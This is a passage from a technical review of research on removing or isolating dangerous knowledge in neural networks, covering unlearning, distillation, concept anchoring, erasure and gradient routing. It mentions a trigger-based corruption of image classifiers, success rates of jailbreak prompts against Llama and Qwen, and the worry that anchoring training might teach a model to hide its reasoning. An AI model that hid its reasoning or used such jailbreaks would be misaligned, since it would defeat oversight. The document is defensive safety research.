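This suggested subtracting the high-variance directions from the activations before computing the forget loss. Adding this step to RMU alone made little difference, with accuracy after retraining at 53.9%, compared with 54.6% without it. It worked much better with two other techniques, one that pushes the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers away from their original directions and one that removes shared directions from each weight update. With those two alone, cybersecurity accuracy was 20.2% after unlearning and 37.2% after retraining. Adding the subtraction step changed these to 25.9% and 31.6%, and MMLU accuracy was 64.7%, close to the original 65.1%.

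This is the strongest result for removal after training among these experiments, but the limitation that Deeb and Roger described applies to it. Xiao and colleagues move the changes into directions that carry information about individual examples. Retraining on T might then fail to restore V because the facts are gone, or because each one is now suppressed separately. Someone with only T could not recover V by retraining in either case, but an auditor could not tell whether the knowledge is still there.

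Removal is also harder because models can often retrieve a fact through several pathways. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that ROME, the editing method that Hase and colleagues could apply at almost any layer, works by inducing excessive attention that suppresses the other pathways without erasing them. The model can therefore still retrieve the old fact if something disturbs the edit.

Deleting the neurons that seem to hold a concept may not remove it for long. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to label names in text. They ranked its neurons by how strongly they responded to location names and zeroed the weights of the top half. The model's score for labelling all kinds of names, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, but recovered to 0.915 after two passes of retraining. The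 concept had moved to earlier layers, often into neurons that had responded to something similar.

Lo and colleagues retrained on the naming task itself, so their result shows how quickly a network can rebuild a concept, not that the concept survived the deletion. Their choice of neurons is also questionable, because in a second model, DistilGPT2, deleting the same number of random neurons damaged performance more than deleting the location neurons did. The speed of recovery still matters for any method that relies on deletion, including isolation during training, because the remaining neurons may hold related concepts that the network can use to rebuild the missing one.

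### Moving the knowledge into new neurons

If a feature is hard to remove because it shares weights with everything else, developers might add spare neurons to the finished model, move the feature into them, and then delete those neurons. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues did this in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025), using image classifiers whose training data included 1,000 corrupted examples. In some experiments, the corruption was a visual trigger that made the classifier give a fixed wrong label. They assumed that developers had found only some of the corrupted examples, so retraining on the remaining data would teach the model the same error again.

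REM first adds randomly initialised neurons to each layer. It then uses NPO to suppress the known bad examples in the original part of the network, which also damages ordinary performance. To repair the damage, it trains on the whole dataset, bad examples included. Every image passes through all the original neurons and a subset of the new ones. The subset is random for most images, but all the known bad examples share a single one, which gives the network a convenient place to relearn the corruption. Meanwhile, the loss keeps pushing those examples out of the original part:

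L = L_redirect(old and new neurons, all data) − L_remove(old neurons, known bad data)

Finally, REM discards the new neurons.

In the trigger experiment, with half of the bad examples known, the original part gave the corrupted label 99% of the time at first and about 10% of the time after REM, which is chance among ten classes. Averaged over different kinds of corruption and different shares of known examples, REM restored the correct label on 81.2% of corrupted images, compared with 64.8% for NPO alone and 53.6% for retraining from scratch without the known bad examples. Accuracy on clean images was 90.5% for both REM and retraining.

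It is less clear how much of this comes from the redirection. Schoepf and colleagues multiply the two accuracies to get one score. The full method scored 73.4, and the version with ordinary fine-tuning in place of redirection scored 69.8, with standard errors of 1.4 and 1.9. A gap of that size makes redirection look more like a modest improvement, although they call it essential.

They also explain why existing knowledge does not move into the new neurons by itself. A trained network's "path of least resistance" is to reuse the neurons that already hold the information, so REM has to suppress the information there first. It does this with NPO, which in language models has left knowledge that returns after brief retraining. Both of REM's accuracy measures test only the finished model's predictions, so they do not show whether a hidden copy remains in the original part of the network. It is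 also unclear whether REM would work on dangerous knowledge in a language model, because such knowledge shares much more with legitimate subjects than a wrong label does with a right one.

### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one's outputs

A more drastic option is to discard the old weights and train a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the desired outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether perfect behaviour shows that an ability is gone. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.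 A third model, which had learned to imitate the same outputs from random weights, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three models had behaved alike before this final training, so the difference had to come from what the bilingual model's weights still contained.

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and companies already use it to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first suppressed Korean in a model with an ordinary unlearning method (gradient ascent, MaxEnt or RMU), then trained a randomly initialised student on the suppressed model's outputs. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on data with all the Korean filtered out. The same approach worked for removing multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

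The result of distillation depends on the teacher model. RMU left the arithmetic model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forbidden operations, while MaxEnt left it with 80% and 1.3%. Distilling from the RMU model gave weaker resistance. *DUET* (2026) likewise found that a student copying all the outputs of a model damaged by gradient ascent lost much of its general knowledge and failed to unlearn properly.

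Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. They replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard and β scales the noise. They then distilled the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged one until it recovered at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retained task, or had gone once through the training data. A larger α gave more resistance to relearning but took longer to repair. At the strongest settings, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires someone to label all of it.

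The gains were smaller for hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, which Lee and colleagues had not trained themselves. Distillation made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning, but MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The team attributes the weaker results to too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original training. A company that already plans to distil its model could add an unlearning step with little extra compute. For anyone else, this kind of removal takes most of the compute of a new training run, and a new run would also let them control where the dangerous knowledge goes.

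## Can a term in the loss put a concept where we choose?

In a very small network, an extra term in the loss can put a concept in a chosen place so precisely that zeroing a few known weights removes it without measurable damage to other concepts. The method relies on the fact that ordinary training leaves open where a feature goes. It has not yet produced results in a language model.

Concept whitening, which Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin introduced for image classifiers in 2020, was an early method for aligning concepts with chosen axes. Whitening transforms a layer's activations so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Whitened activations stay white under any rotation, so the method can use example images of each concept to find a rotation that lines up the concepts with the axes. Fraser and Wielopolski report that this doesn't hurt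 performance, but it requires a dataset of examples for each concept. Their method, Sparse Concept Anchoring, needs very few labels and leaves most of the space unconstrained.

### Terms that pull and terms that push

Fraser and Wielopolski tested the method on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The input is a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. An encoder turns it into a list z of four or five numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the colour from that list alone. Before decoding, the network divides z by its length:

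ẑ = z/‖z‖

Every activation then lies on a sphere of radius 1, and the dot product of two activations is the cosine of the angle between them. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a weighted sum of some of the following terms, where v is a chosen direction of length 1 and D is a chosen set of dimensions.

| Term | Formula | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | average of (ẑᵢ·ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs in a batch | all examples | spreads activations over the sphere |
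| Anchor | 1 − ẑ·v | labelled examples | pulls the concept towards v |
| Subspace | Σẑᵢ² over dimensions outside D | labelled examples | pulls the concept into D |
| Anti-anchor | max(0, ẑ·v) | all examples | pushes activations at least 90 degrees from v |
| Anti-subspace | Σẑᵢ² over dimensions in D | all examples | pushes activations out of D |

The exponent of 100 means the separation term affects only activations that are nearly parallel or nearly opposite. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 contributes less than 0.00003. The anchor term is 0 for an activation that points along v, 1 for one at right angles to it and 2 for one that points the opposite way. The subspace term suits concepts such as hue that need more than one direction. It draws labelled examples into the chosen dimensions without fixing where each one goes within them.

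### Suppressing red, then deleting it

The concept to isolate was red. Each training run drew 96,064 samples from a grid of 512 colours. Pure red got the label "red" 8% of the time, and the chance fell steeply for colours less like it. This gave about 83 labels per run, or 0.09% of the samples. That is very little supervision, although the network saw the same few colours many times. Pure red, for example, appeared about 190 times on average and was labelled about 15 times.

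In the first version, which used attraction only, the middle layer had four dimensions and the anchor for red was v = (1, 0, 0, 0). A subspace term also drew vivid colours towards the first two dimensions, mainly to make the layout easier to read. Fraser and Wielopolski then suppressed red by projecting v out of the activations. If pure red sits exactly at v, this leaves a list of zeros, and the decoder has to rely on its biases, the constants that it adds whatever the input. Suppose these produce middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Pure red is (1, 0, 0), so the mean squared error should be

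[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²]/3 = 0.25.

The measured error was 0.284. The decoder actually produced a dark grey, which may explain the difference. The error on lime, purple and cyan stayed at 0.00.

Next, they deleted red's dimension from the same model by zeroing the weights that write to it and read from it. The error rose by 0.33 on red, but also by 0.34 on cyan. Cyan is the opposite of red, and the network had put it towards the other end of the same axis. The anchor term did not prevent this because it affects only examples with the red label. Suppression had spared cyan because, as defined in the paper's appendix, it acts only on activations with a positive cosine to v, whereas deleting the dimension removes both ends of the axis.

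The expected error after deletion is 1/3, for a different reason. The deletion happens before the network divides z by its length. Without its main coordinate, red has only small leftover values in the other dimensions, and the division scales these up to length 1. The decoder therefore receives a normal-looking activation pointing in a more or less arbitrary direction. If the resulting colour is uniformly random, the average squared error is 1/3 in each channel, and so is the mean across channels.

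To protect cyan, Fraser and Wielopolski trained a second version with two repelling terms. An anti-subspace term pushed every colour out of the first dimension, and an anti-anchor term pushed every colour away from the far end of red's axis, where cyan had been. Deleting the dimension then raised the error on red by 0.34 and had no measurable effect on cyan or any of the other colours they list. Ablation needs exclusive isolation because zeroing weights removes everything a dimension carries.

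The second version also had five dimensions instead of four and an extra hidden layer on each side, so some of the improvement may come from the added capacity. The subspace term for vivid colours did not cause the damage to cyan, though. In a four-dimensional model trained with the red anchor as its only concept term, deletion still raised the error on cyan by 0.25.

They also tried a concept that needs more than one direction. They confined vivid colours to two dimensions and then deleted both. The errors on red, lime, cyan and purple rose by 0.16 to 0.33, while black, grey and white were unaffected.

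### How reliable is the placement?

The results for red come from the best networks, not typical ones. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each experiment. They measured selectivity by R², the share of the variation in error between colours that similarity to red explains. They compared the networks on selectivity, reconstruction loss and how closely the layout followed the plan, and kept those on the Pareto frontier, which no other network beat on one measure without doing worse on another. They then chose the most selective of the 4 networks kept for suppression (R² of 0.99) and of the 22 kept for deletion (R² of 0.98).

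Across all 60 runs, R² was 0.95 ± 0.02 for suppression and 0.86 ± 0.15 for deletion, so suppression worked about equally well from any random start, while deletion's results varied more. A developer can train dozens of these networks and keep the best, because each takes only 1,500 short training steps. The variation would matter much more for a large language model, which is too expensive to train more than a few times.

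The method also needed careful tuning. Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights for the loss terms that worked, and a simple calculation suggests why. Let x be pure red's coordinate on its own axis, a the weight of the anchor term and s the weight of the anti-subspace term. Pure red has its label only 8% of the time, so the two terms together contribute on average

0.08a(1 − x) + sx².

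If we ignore the other terms, this is smallest at x = 0.04a/s. With equal weights, red would settle at 0.04 on the axis reserved for it, and moving it to 1 would require an anchor weight 25 times the repulsion weight. Fraser and Wielopolski avoided this conflict by changing the weights during training. Repulsion was strong at first, to clear the dimension, and fell almost to zero by the middle of training as the anchor became the dominant term.

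This conflict could be more serious in a model where labels are rare and concepts are vague, because the repelling terms push an unlabelled example of a concept away from its reserved place and the anchor doesn't pull it back. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a 2026 post, responds to the worry that such training would teach a model to hide its thinking. It argues that the training adds no gradient signal against representing any concept and only indicates where the concept should go. This is true of the anchor, which makes it importantly different from penalties that suppress a feature everywhere. But while the repelling terms are active, they push the concept out of its reserved place along with everything else, and a larger network might learn to encode it somewhere that the anchor's later pull doesn't reach.

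### Why a transformer is harder

Complete isolation is unusually easy in the colour network because everything the decoder receives about the colour passes through the four or five numbers that the loss terms control. A transformer has no such bottleneck. It could carry a concept past the constrained layer in its residual stream, or use attention to recover the concept from earlier tokens where it appeared.

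The 2026 post reports no results in transformers and still lists them as the most pressing next step. It leaves open which layers to constrain and how many labels an abstract concept would need. Fraser and Wielopolski plan to label whole passages by their source or with an automatic classifier, then apply a weak pull to every token in them. Many tokens in a passage about deception have little to do with deception, so the labels would be much noisier than those for red. They hope the method tolerates noisy labels well enough to handle this. They also don't know how many concepts they could anchor before the loss terms began to interfere with one another or with the model's main task.

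*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proposes constraining a language model's internal features to be almost orthogonal, so that changing one has little effect on the others. This would reduce the overlap between features, which is part of the problem, but would not by itself put a particular feature in a known place.

### What if the concept is not linear?

Projection and deletion both assume that a concept occupies a direction or a subspace. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, argue that harmfulness often does not, and that a concept encoded non-linearly cannot be erased cleanly. They therefore try to make the encoding more linear through training. The impossibility claim is wrong as stated, but the underlying problem is real.

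The linear case is well understood. *LEACE* (2023) shows how to remove all correlation between the activations x and a concept Z while changing the activations as little as possible. It applies a map r(x) = Px + b with P·Cov(x, Z) = 0. This protects only against linear predictors. Suppose the activations lie in a plane, with harmless requests on a circle of radius 1, harmful ones on a concentric circle of radius 2, and the angle encoding the topic. If each kind of request is spread evenly around its circle, both have the same average, so the correlation with harm is already zero and a linear eraser removes nothing. The distance from the centre still separates the two kinds perfectly.

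Projecting out one direction would not hide the difference, because the harmful points would still spread twice as far along the other. Projecting out both would hide it but would also erase the information about the topic. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) notes more generally that linear projection may have to remove extra dimensions to erase a concept encoded non-linearly, and that those dimensions can also hold other information.

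Yang and colleagues' theorem goes much further. It assumes that x has finite variance, that Z is a category such as "harmful" or "harmless", and that x carries some information about Z. It then considers every function r, linear or not, for which r(x) is statistically independent of Z, and measures the damage by the average squared change to the activations:

J(r) = E‖r(x) − x‖²

(The full version allows some directions to count more than others.) According to the theorem, any such function that isn't constant does more damage than replacing every activation with the overall average, which would erase all information. If this were true, erasing harmfulness while keeping any other information would always change the activations more than erasing everything.

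The two circles are a counterexample. Moving every point to radius 1.5 without changing its angle removes all information about harm and keeps the topic intact. Each point moves by 0.5, so J = 0.25. Replacing every point with the average, which is the centre, gives J = (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5. The proof fails because it treats r(x) as constant once Z is known. Independence requires only that r(x) have the same distribution for every value of Z, so r(x) can still vary with the topic. The theorem would also rule out clean erasure in the easy cases where harm and topic have perpendicular directions, because it doesn't assume that the encoding is non-linear. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, still describes clean erasure as infeasible in the general non-linear setting.

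*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives conditions under which non-linear erasure does work. Its method trains an autoencoder to produce a code that is independent of the concept, and to reconstruct the activation from that code and the concept's label. If both the independence and the reconstruction are perfect, the code reveals nothing about the concept but keeps the rest of the activation's information, and changing the label steers the activation exactly. In the example with circles, the code would be the angle.

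In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) could stop particular non-linear classifiers from detecting a concept, but other kinds could still detect it. No erasure method can avoid damage where a harmful concept overlaps with a harmless topic, as biological weapons do with biology. A concept would still be easier to find and remove if it were confined to a small linear subspace, so it is worth asking whether training can put it there.

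### Gathering a concept through the training data

Yang and colleagues' method, Concept Concentration (COCA), changes the training data and keeps the ordinary loss for predicting text. Because it adds no loss term for activations, developers do not choose where the concept goes. Yang and colleagues took 10,000 illegal requests and 60,000 helpful ones and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers to fit a template. The template's steps are to reason about the request, name the concepts involved, check whether any are unsafe, decide whether to refuse, and reply. They hope that a model trained to name harmful concepts will represent them along a common direction.

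They used the data to train small edits to a model's activations with two existing methods. LoFiT adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads, and ReFT learns an edit within a small subspace of the hidden activations. They then tested six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. With LoFiT on Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 44.9% with ordinary refusal data to 10.4% with the rewritten data. With ReFT it fell from 44.3% to 22.4%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it fell from 40.0% to 16.9% with LoFiT and from 39.5% to 20.6% with ReFT. Llama's average score on maths and coding with LoFiT barely changed, from 43.6% to 44.3%, and Qwen refused fewer harmless requests. Attacks that disguised a request as code remained the hardest to stop, succeeding 36% of the time against Llama with LoFiT.

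Much of these large improvements could come from reasoning before answering, rather than from concentrating the concept. Yang and colleagues also used LoFiT to train the models on another dataset that teaches reasoning about safety, without COCA's template. This reduced the attack success rate to 17.1% in Llama and 18.6% in Qwen, reductions about 80% and 93% as large as COCA's. Naming the specific concepts still seems to help, since every kind of attack succeeded more often when the researchers replaced the names with one generic phrase.

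Their direct evidence for concentration is a plot of activations at a middle layer of Llama, in which harmful and helpful requests separate more clearly after COCA. They also offer a mathematical argument about a simplified model with one output that predicts whether a request is harmful, Z, and another that decides whether to refuse. At any point where training stops, they derive

Cov(h, Z) = (α + γ)w

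where h is the activation, w holds the weights of the harm predictor, γ is the strength of a penalty on large weights and α is a constant. They conclude that the information about harm has gathered along w. But when Z is a yes-or-no label, Cov(h, Z) is a single vector in any model, whether or not COCA has trained it. The equation adds only that this vector lines up with w, and the derivation assumes that activations vary about equally in all directions. It also concerns correlation alone, which is zero in the example with two circles, so it can't show that training has turned non-linear information into linear information.

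Calling the result "erasure" is also misleading, because a model that names the unsafe concept before refusing has to represent that concept. Its refusal probably depends on that representation, so deleting the direction might make the model less safe. The jailbreak tests show that COCA makes refusals more robust, but they don't test isolation. That would require deleting the supposed direction and checking what the model could still do.

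### Dividing a network without labels

Labels are a weak point of both anchoring and COCA, because someone has to decide which examples are red or harmful. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested a loss term that needs no labels. It divides the neurons on each side of a weight matrix W into k groups, pairs the groups up, and measures how much of the connection strength stays within a pair:

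C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² within matching groups)/(sum of all Wᵢⱼ²)

A weight matrix's clusterability, C, equals 1 when its k groups don't interact and is about 1/k when the weights ignore the grouping. Training minimises the ordinary loss minus λC, where a larger λ favours separation more strongly. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had already used training to make simple networks more clusterable, with little loss of accuracy.

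Golechha and colleagues first looked for groups in an ordinary image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Even when a clustering algorithm chose the two groups, C was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random groups. With the new term in the loss, they could separate groups completely in a small transformer that still solved its task, modular addition.

The separation also made circuits smaller, which gives an auditor less to examine. A circuit here is what remains of the network after pruning every connection that doesn't contribute to recognising a given class. Circuits in the CIFAR-10 classifier trained without the term had on average 61.25% more parameters than in the one trained with it. The term acts against only 1,024 connections out of 271,424 parameters, so removing those connections can't explain the difference, and training must have reorganised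 the rest of the network.

But the groups didn't become more specialised. One group in the clustered classifier was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but arbitrary groups in the ordinary classifier specialised in classes too. In a Gemma model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, groups hardly specialised by topic with or without the term, and the term made performance worse. The formula helps explain this because it depends only on the weights and not on any examples, so a network with four groups can reach C = 1 even if each group contributes equally to every topic. In experiments with toy networks, Béna and Goodman (2021) likewise found that a modular structure does not generally guarantee that the modules have different functions.

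In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) tested the clusterability term on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The term reduced accuracy and did not produce groups with meaningful roles. Making groups of neurons compete for inputs worked better. For each image, only the most active group in a layer stays on. One loss term favours a clear winner for each image, and another favours equal use of the groups across many images, to stop one group from winning every time. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's, and classes of the same general type, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance.

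The competition terms use no class labels, so the developer doesn't decide which group will handle dogs. To make a particular group hold hazardous biology, the developer would have to tie that group to specific training examples.

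## Can we control which part of the network learns from which data?

Cloud and colleagues developed gradient routing, which controls which weights each training example can change. They used it in small networks to reserve separate parts for digits, the word "California", knowledge of trees and knowledge of viruses. Their most promising finding is that a reserved part tends to collect related material that nobody labelled. But in both language models where they tried deleting the reserved part, doing so also damaged the rest of the model.

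### Masking the backward pass

Training on an example has two stages. In the forward pass, the network computes its prediction and the loss. In the backward pass, an algorithm called backpropagation works back from the loss towards the input, calculating how much each activation and weight affected the loss. Suppose v is a value inside the network and each u is a value that the network computes directly from v. Backpropagation finds the effect of v on the loss L by adding up its effects through every u:

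∂L/∂v = Σ (∂L/∂u)(∂u/∂v)

Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number α, which the developer chooses for that connection and that example:

∂̃L/∂̃v = Σ α(∂̃L/∂̃u)(∂u/∂v)

The tildes mark gradients that have passed through the masks. Setting α to 1 everywhere gives ordinary backpropagation. Setting it to 0 on a connection stops the network from learning from the example through that connection, and a value between 0 and 1 slows that learning. A negative α reverses it, so the weights behind the connection move in the direction that makes the prediction worse. Every connection could have its own α for every example, but Cloud and colleagues mask only a few layers and use the same mask for all examples of one kind.

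In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, the core of the method takes two lines:

```
h = layer(x)
x = m * h + (1 - m) * h.detach()
```

Here h is a layer's output and m is the mask. The detach function returns the same number but makes the library treat it as a constant during the backward pass. If h is 5, the second line gives 0 × 5 + 1 × 5 = 5 when m is 0 and 1 × 5 + 0 × 5 = 5 when m is 1, so the mask doesn't change the forward pass. The derivative with respect to h is m, so the learning signal passes through when m is 1 and stops when m is 0. The extra multiplications add almost no computation compared with the rest of training.

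Because the mask affects only learning, every part of the network still contributes to every prediction, and the trained model needs no labels to run. A mask on a layer's output also blocks the gradient flowing back through it to earlier layers, so those layers learn from the example only through the connections left open.

### Splitting digits between two halves of a code

The simplest test used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder that encoded each 784-pixel image as 32 numbers. Training on images of 0 to 4 could change the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and training on images of 5 to 9 only through the last 16. The main decoder used all 32.

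To check the separation, they trained another decoder on the last 16 numbers alone, without letting its training affect the encoder. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 on 5 to 9 and 0.32 on 0 to 4, where it drew nearly the same picture for every input. Separating the digits is hard because they share strokes. When the team trained an ordinary autoencoder only on 5 to 9, a decoder could still reconstruct 0 to 4 from its code with an error of 0.08, so leaving data out of training doesn't guarantee that the network can't represent it.

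Routing did not achieve the split by itself. The loss also included an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the 32 numbers and a weaker penalty on correlations between the two halves. Without either penalty, and with a separate main decoder for each group of digits, the error from the last 16 numbers was 0.09 on 0 to 4 and 0.08 on 5 to 9, so the two groups were not separated. This is probably because features learned from the strokes of an 8 also respond to a 3. Routing stops the reconstruction loss from reinforcing that response but doesn't remove it. The L1 penalty removes it by pushing the last 16 numbers towards zero on images of 0 to 4, where the reconstruction loss no longer counteracts it.

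The L1 penalty produces much of the separation between the two groups of digits when the data are cleanly divided. An autoencoder trained with this penalty on only the digits 5 to 9, without routing, had an error of 0.27 on 0 to 4 and 0.11 on 5 to 9. An autoencoder trained on all ten digits with the penalties but no routing had an error of 0.13 on both groups. Routing therefore lets a single network learn every digit and still keep the two groups separate.

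Cloud and colleagues call this separation "unnatural" for a network that encodes digits, and think that is why the separation needs such heavy penalties. They found a similar split in a classifier that sorts photographs into 100 classes, but its accuracy fell significantly. Brief checks suggested that the routing, rather than the penalty, caused the loss of accuracy.

### One dimension for "California"

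Cloud and colleagues next applied routing to a language model's residual stream. They trained a 20-layer transformer with 303 million parameters on educational web pages. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient through every dimension of the residual stream except the first, from layer 6 to layer 18. The network trained normally on all other tokens.

A transformer's final layer has one vector for each token, and a token becomes more likely when the activations point along its vector. After training, the vector for "California" was the closest in direction to the reserved dimension. The next closest were for fragments and variants of the same word, then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, although the researchers had routed only one token. The 300 closest tokens included "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds", but also "villain" and "timeout".

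They could then steer the model by changing a single number. Subtracting 30 from the reserved dimension after layer 10 made the model mention California in four of five samples, one of them about the state's wine industry. None of the five samples without steering mentioned California.

The list of related words is weaker evidence than it looks. Words with similar uses have similar vectors in ordinary models too, so aligning "California" with a chosen axis would probably also partly align "Oregon" with it. Steering can also work with little isolation, so the experiment does not establish that the model encodes California only in the reserved dimension.

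### Absorption, in a network with two paths

Even so, the result is an example of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption, in which routing a few examples localises a feature that many other examples use. They suggest that the labelled examples first create useful features in the reserved part. Those features then reduce the error on related unlabelled examples, because the reserved part is active for them too. This weakens the training signal that would lead the rest of the network to learn the same features.

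A toy network can illustrate how this could happen, though it isn't evidence about real models. The network has two paths that each produce a number, and the two numbers should add up to 1. Half the examples are labelled, and these update only path one. The unlabelled examples update both paths.

Suppose first that each path is a single weight, a or b, and that both start at zero. The error on every example is e = 1 − a − b. Gradient descent on the loss ½e² changes a weight in proportion to e whenever an example is allowed to update it. Path one learns from every example and path two from only half of them, so with step size η the average changes are

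Δa = ηe and Δb = ½ηe.

Path two always gains half as much as path one. Training stops when a + b = 1, at a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. Deleting path one would leave a third of the feature in place.

Now let each path multiply two weights together, so that the outputs are a₁a₂ and b₁b₂, and start all four weights at 0.01. The gradient for a₁ contains a factor of a₂, because a₁ affects the output only through a₂. A path therefore learns faster the stronger it already is. The two weights in each path remain equal, so we can write them as a and b:

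Δa = ηea and Δb = ½ηeb.

Dividing by the weights gives Δa/a = ηe and Δb/b = ½ηe, so log b grows half as fast as log a. When a has grown by a factor of k, b has grown by a factor of √k. By the end, path one produces almost all of the output, so a is close to 1 and has grown about 100-fold. Path two's weights have grown only 10-fold, to 0.1, and its output is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Deleting path one would remove about 99% of the feature, even though half the examples had no label.

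The two-weight version depends on which path learns a feature faster, and researchers have studied this competition in networks without routing. *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) analysed networks whose parallel paths feed the same output. Shallow paths split each feature arbitrarily, while deeper ones tended to concentrate it in a single path, determined by small differences in the starting weights. Routing could determine which path learns the feature by giving the chosen path more to learn from.

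The starting weights have to be small. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) found this kind of race in networks with small initial weights. In networks with large initial weights, the random starting structure persisted throughout learning. The toy model behaves similarly. If its four weights start at 0.5 instead of 0.01, path two ends with 0.39.

Large training steps can also undo the concentration in deeper networks, according to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*. If the loss curves too sharply around a solution, big steps overshoot it and cannot settle there. For paths that each multiply L weights and have outputs σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the curvature is

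LΣσ^(2 − 2/L).

With two weights per path, this is 2(σ₁ + σ₂), which equals 2 however the paths divide the feature, so the toy model is unaffected. With three weights per path, it is 3 when one path holds the whole feature and about 2.4 when two paths share it equally. Kim and Lee show that large steps first let one path dominate and then push part of the feature back into the others. They did not study routing, so it isn't clear whether blocking the labelled updates would be enough to keep the feature from returning to the other paths.

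### When only one part runs at a time

An earlier method, from *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), separates the forward pass as well as the learning. It replaces every feed-forward layer of a transformer with eight versions called experts, one for each source of text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. During training, only the expert for the document's source runs, so the others neither contribute to the prediction nor learn from the document.

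This isolates knowledge fairly well when every document has a correct label. Gururangan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In their smallest model, average perplexity over the eight sources was 18.2 with all the experts available and 28.5 when they disabled the expert for the source they were testing. Models retrained without that source averaged 30.6, so disabling an expert raised perplexity about 83% as much as never training on its data. But the experts share attention layers and word embeddings, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model has fully forgotten its material.

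DEMix doesn't produce absorption. If only one path of the toy network ran at a time, labelled examples would train path one until it output 1 by itself. Unlabelled examples would use path two, which would also have to learn to output 1 without path one. Deleting path one would then not change path two's output. The table shows path two's final output, with the weights in the two-weight version starting at 0.01.

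| Share of examples labelled | Both paths run, one weight each | Both paths run, two weights each | One path runs at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.0003 | 1 |

Data filtering would fail here too, because the network would still learn the whole feature from the unlabelled examples after the labelled ones were discarded. However, the toy setup favours routing because it assumes that labelled and unlabelled examples need exactly the same feature.

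### Removing trees from children's stories

Cloud and colleagues made this comparison in a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about 20% of the total. To simulate incomplete labelling, they labelled only some of these stories and treated the others as ordinary training data.

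Their procedure is called Expand, Route, Ablate. They added 64 neurons to the feed-forward part of each of the first five layers. They then trained the whole model from scratch, letting the added neurons learn normally from every token but restricting what the original neurons in those layers learned from labelled forget stories. Finally, they deleted the added neurons and repaired some of the damage by retraining on 64 ordinary stories, which usually took one or two steps.

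The restriction varied from token to token. "Tree" occurs only in the forget set, so its α for the original neurons was −0.75, which trained those neurons to predict it less well. "Bird" is about four times as common in the forget set as in other stories, and its α was roughly 0.27. Words that are common everywhere, such as "the", trained the original neurons almost normally.

With incomplete labels, this worked better than data filtering. Deleting the added neurons raised the loss on forget stories by more than retraining without the labelled stories did, and the advantage remained after the researchers retrained each model on 64 forget stories. DEMix failed, as the toy example predicts. When some forget stories were unlabelled, disabling the forget expert made the model better at predicting forget stories, because the other expert had learned from the unlabelled ones and from a much larger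 body of text.

With complete labels, data filtering was the most resistant to retraining, as expected, since the model had never seen the material. RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations, raised the forget loss most at first, but retraining undid most of the increase. Expand, Route, Ablate was about as resistant as RMU once the researchers allowed for the general damage it caused, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

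A control experiment supports the claim that routing put the knowledge in the added neurons. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with the same extra neurons but no routing, and deleting those neurons had a negligible effect. This is close to the comparison needed to show isolation, but the control neurons held little of anything, so it doesn't show that the routed neurons held only knowledge of trees. They evidently held more, because deleting them also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

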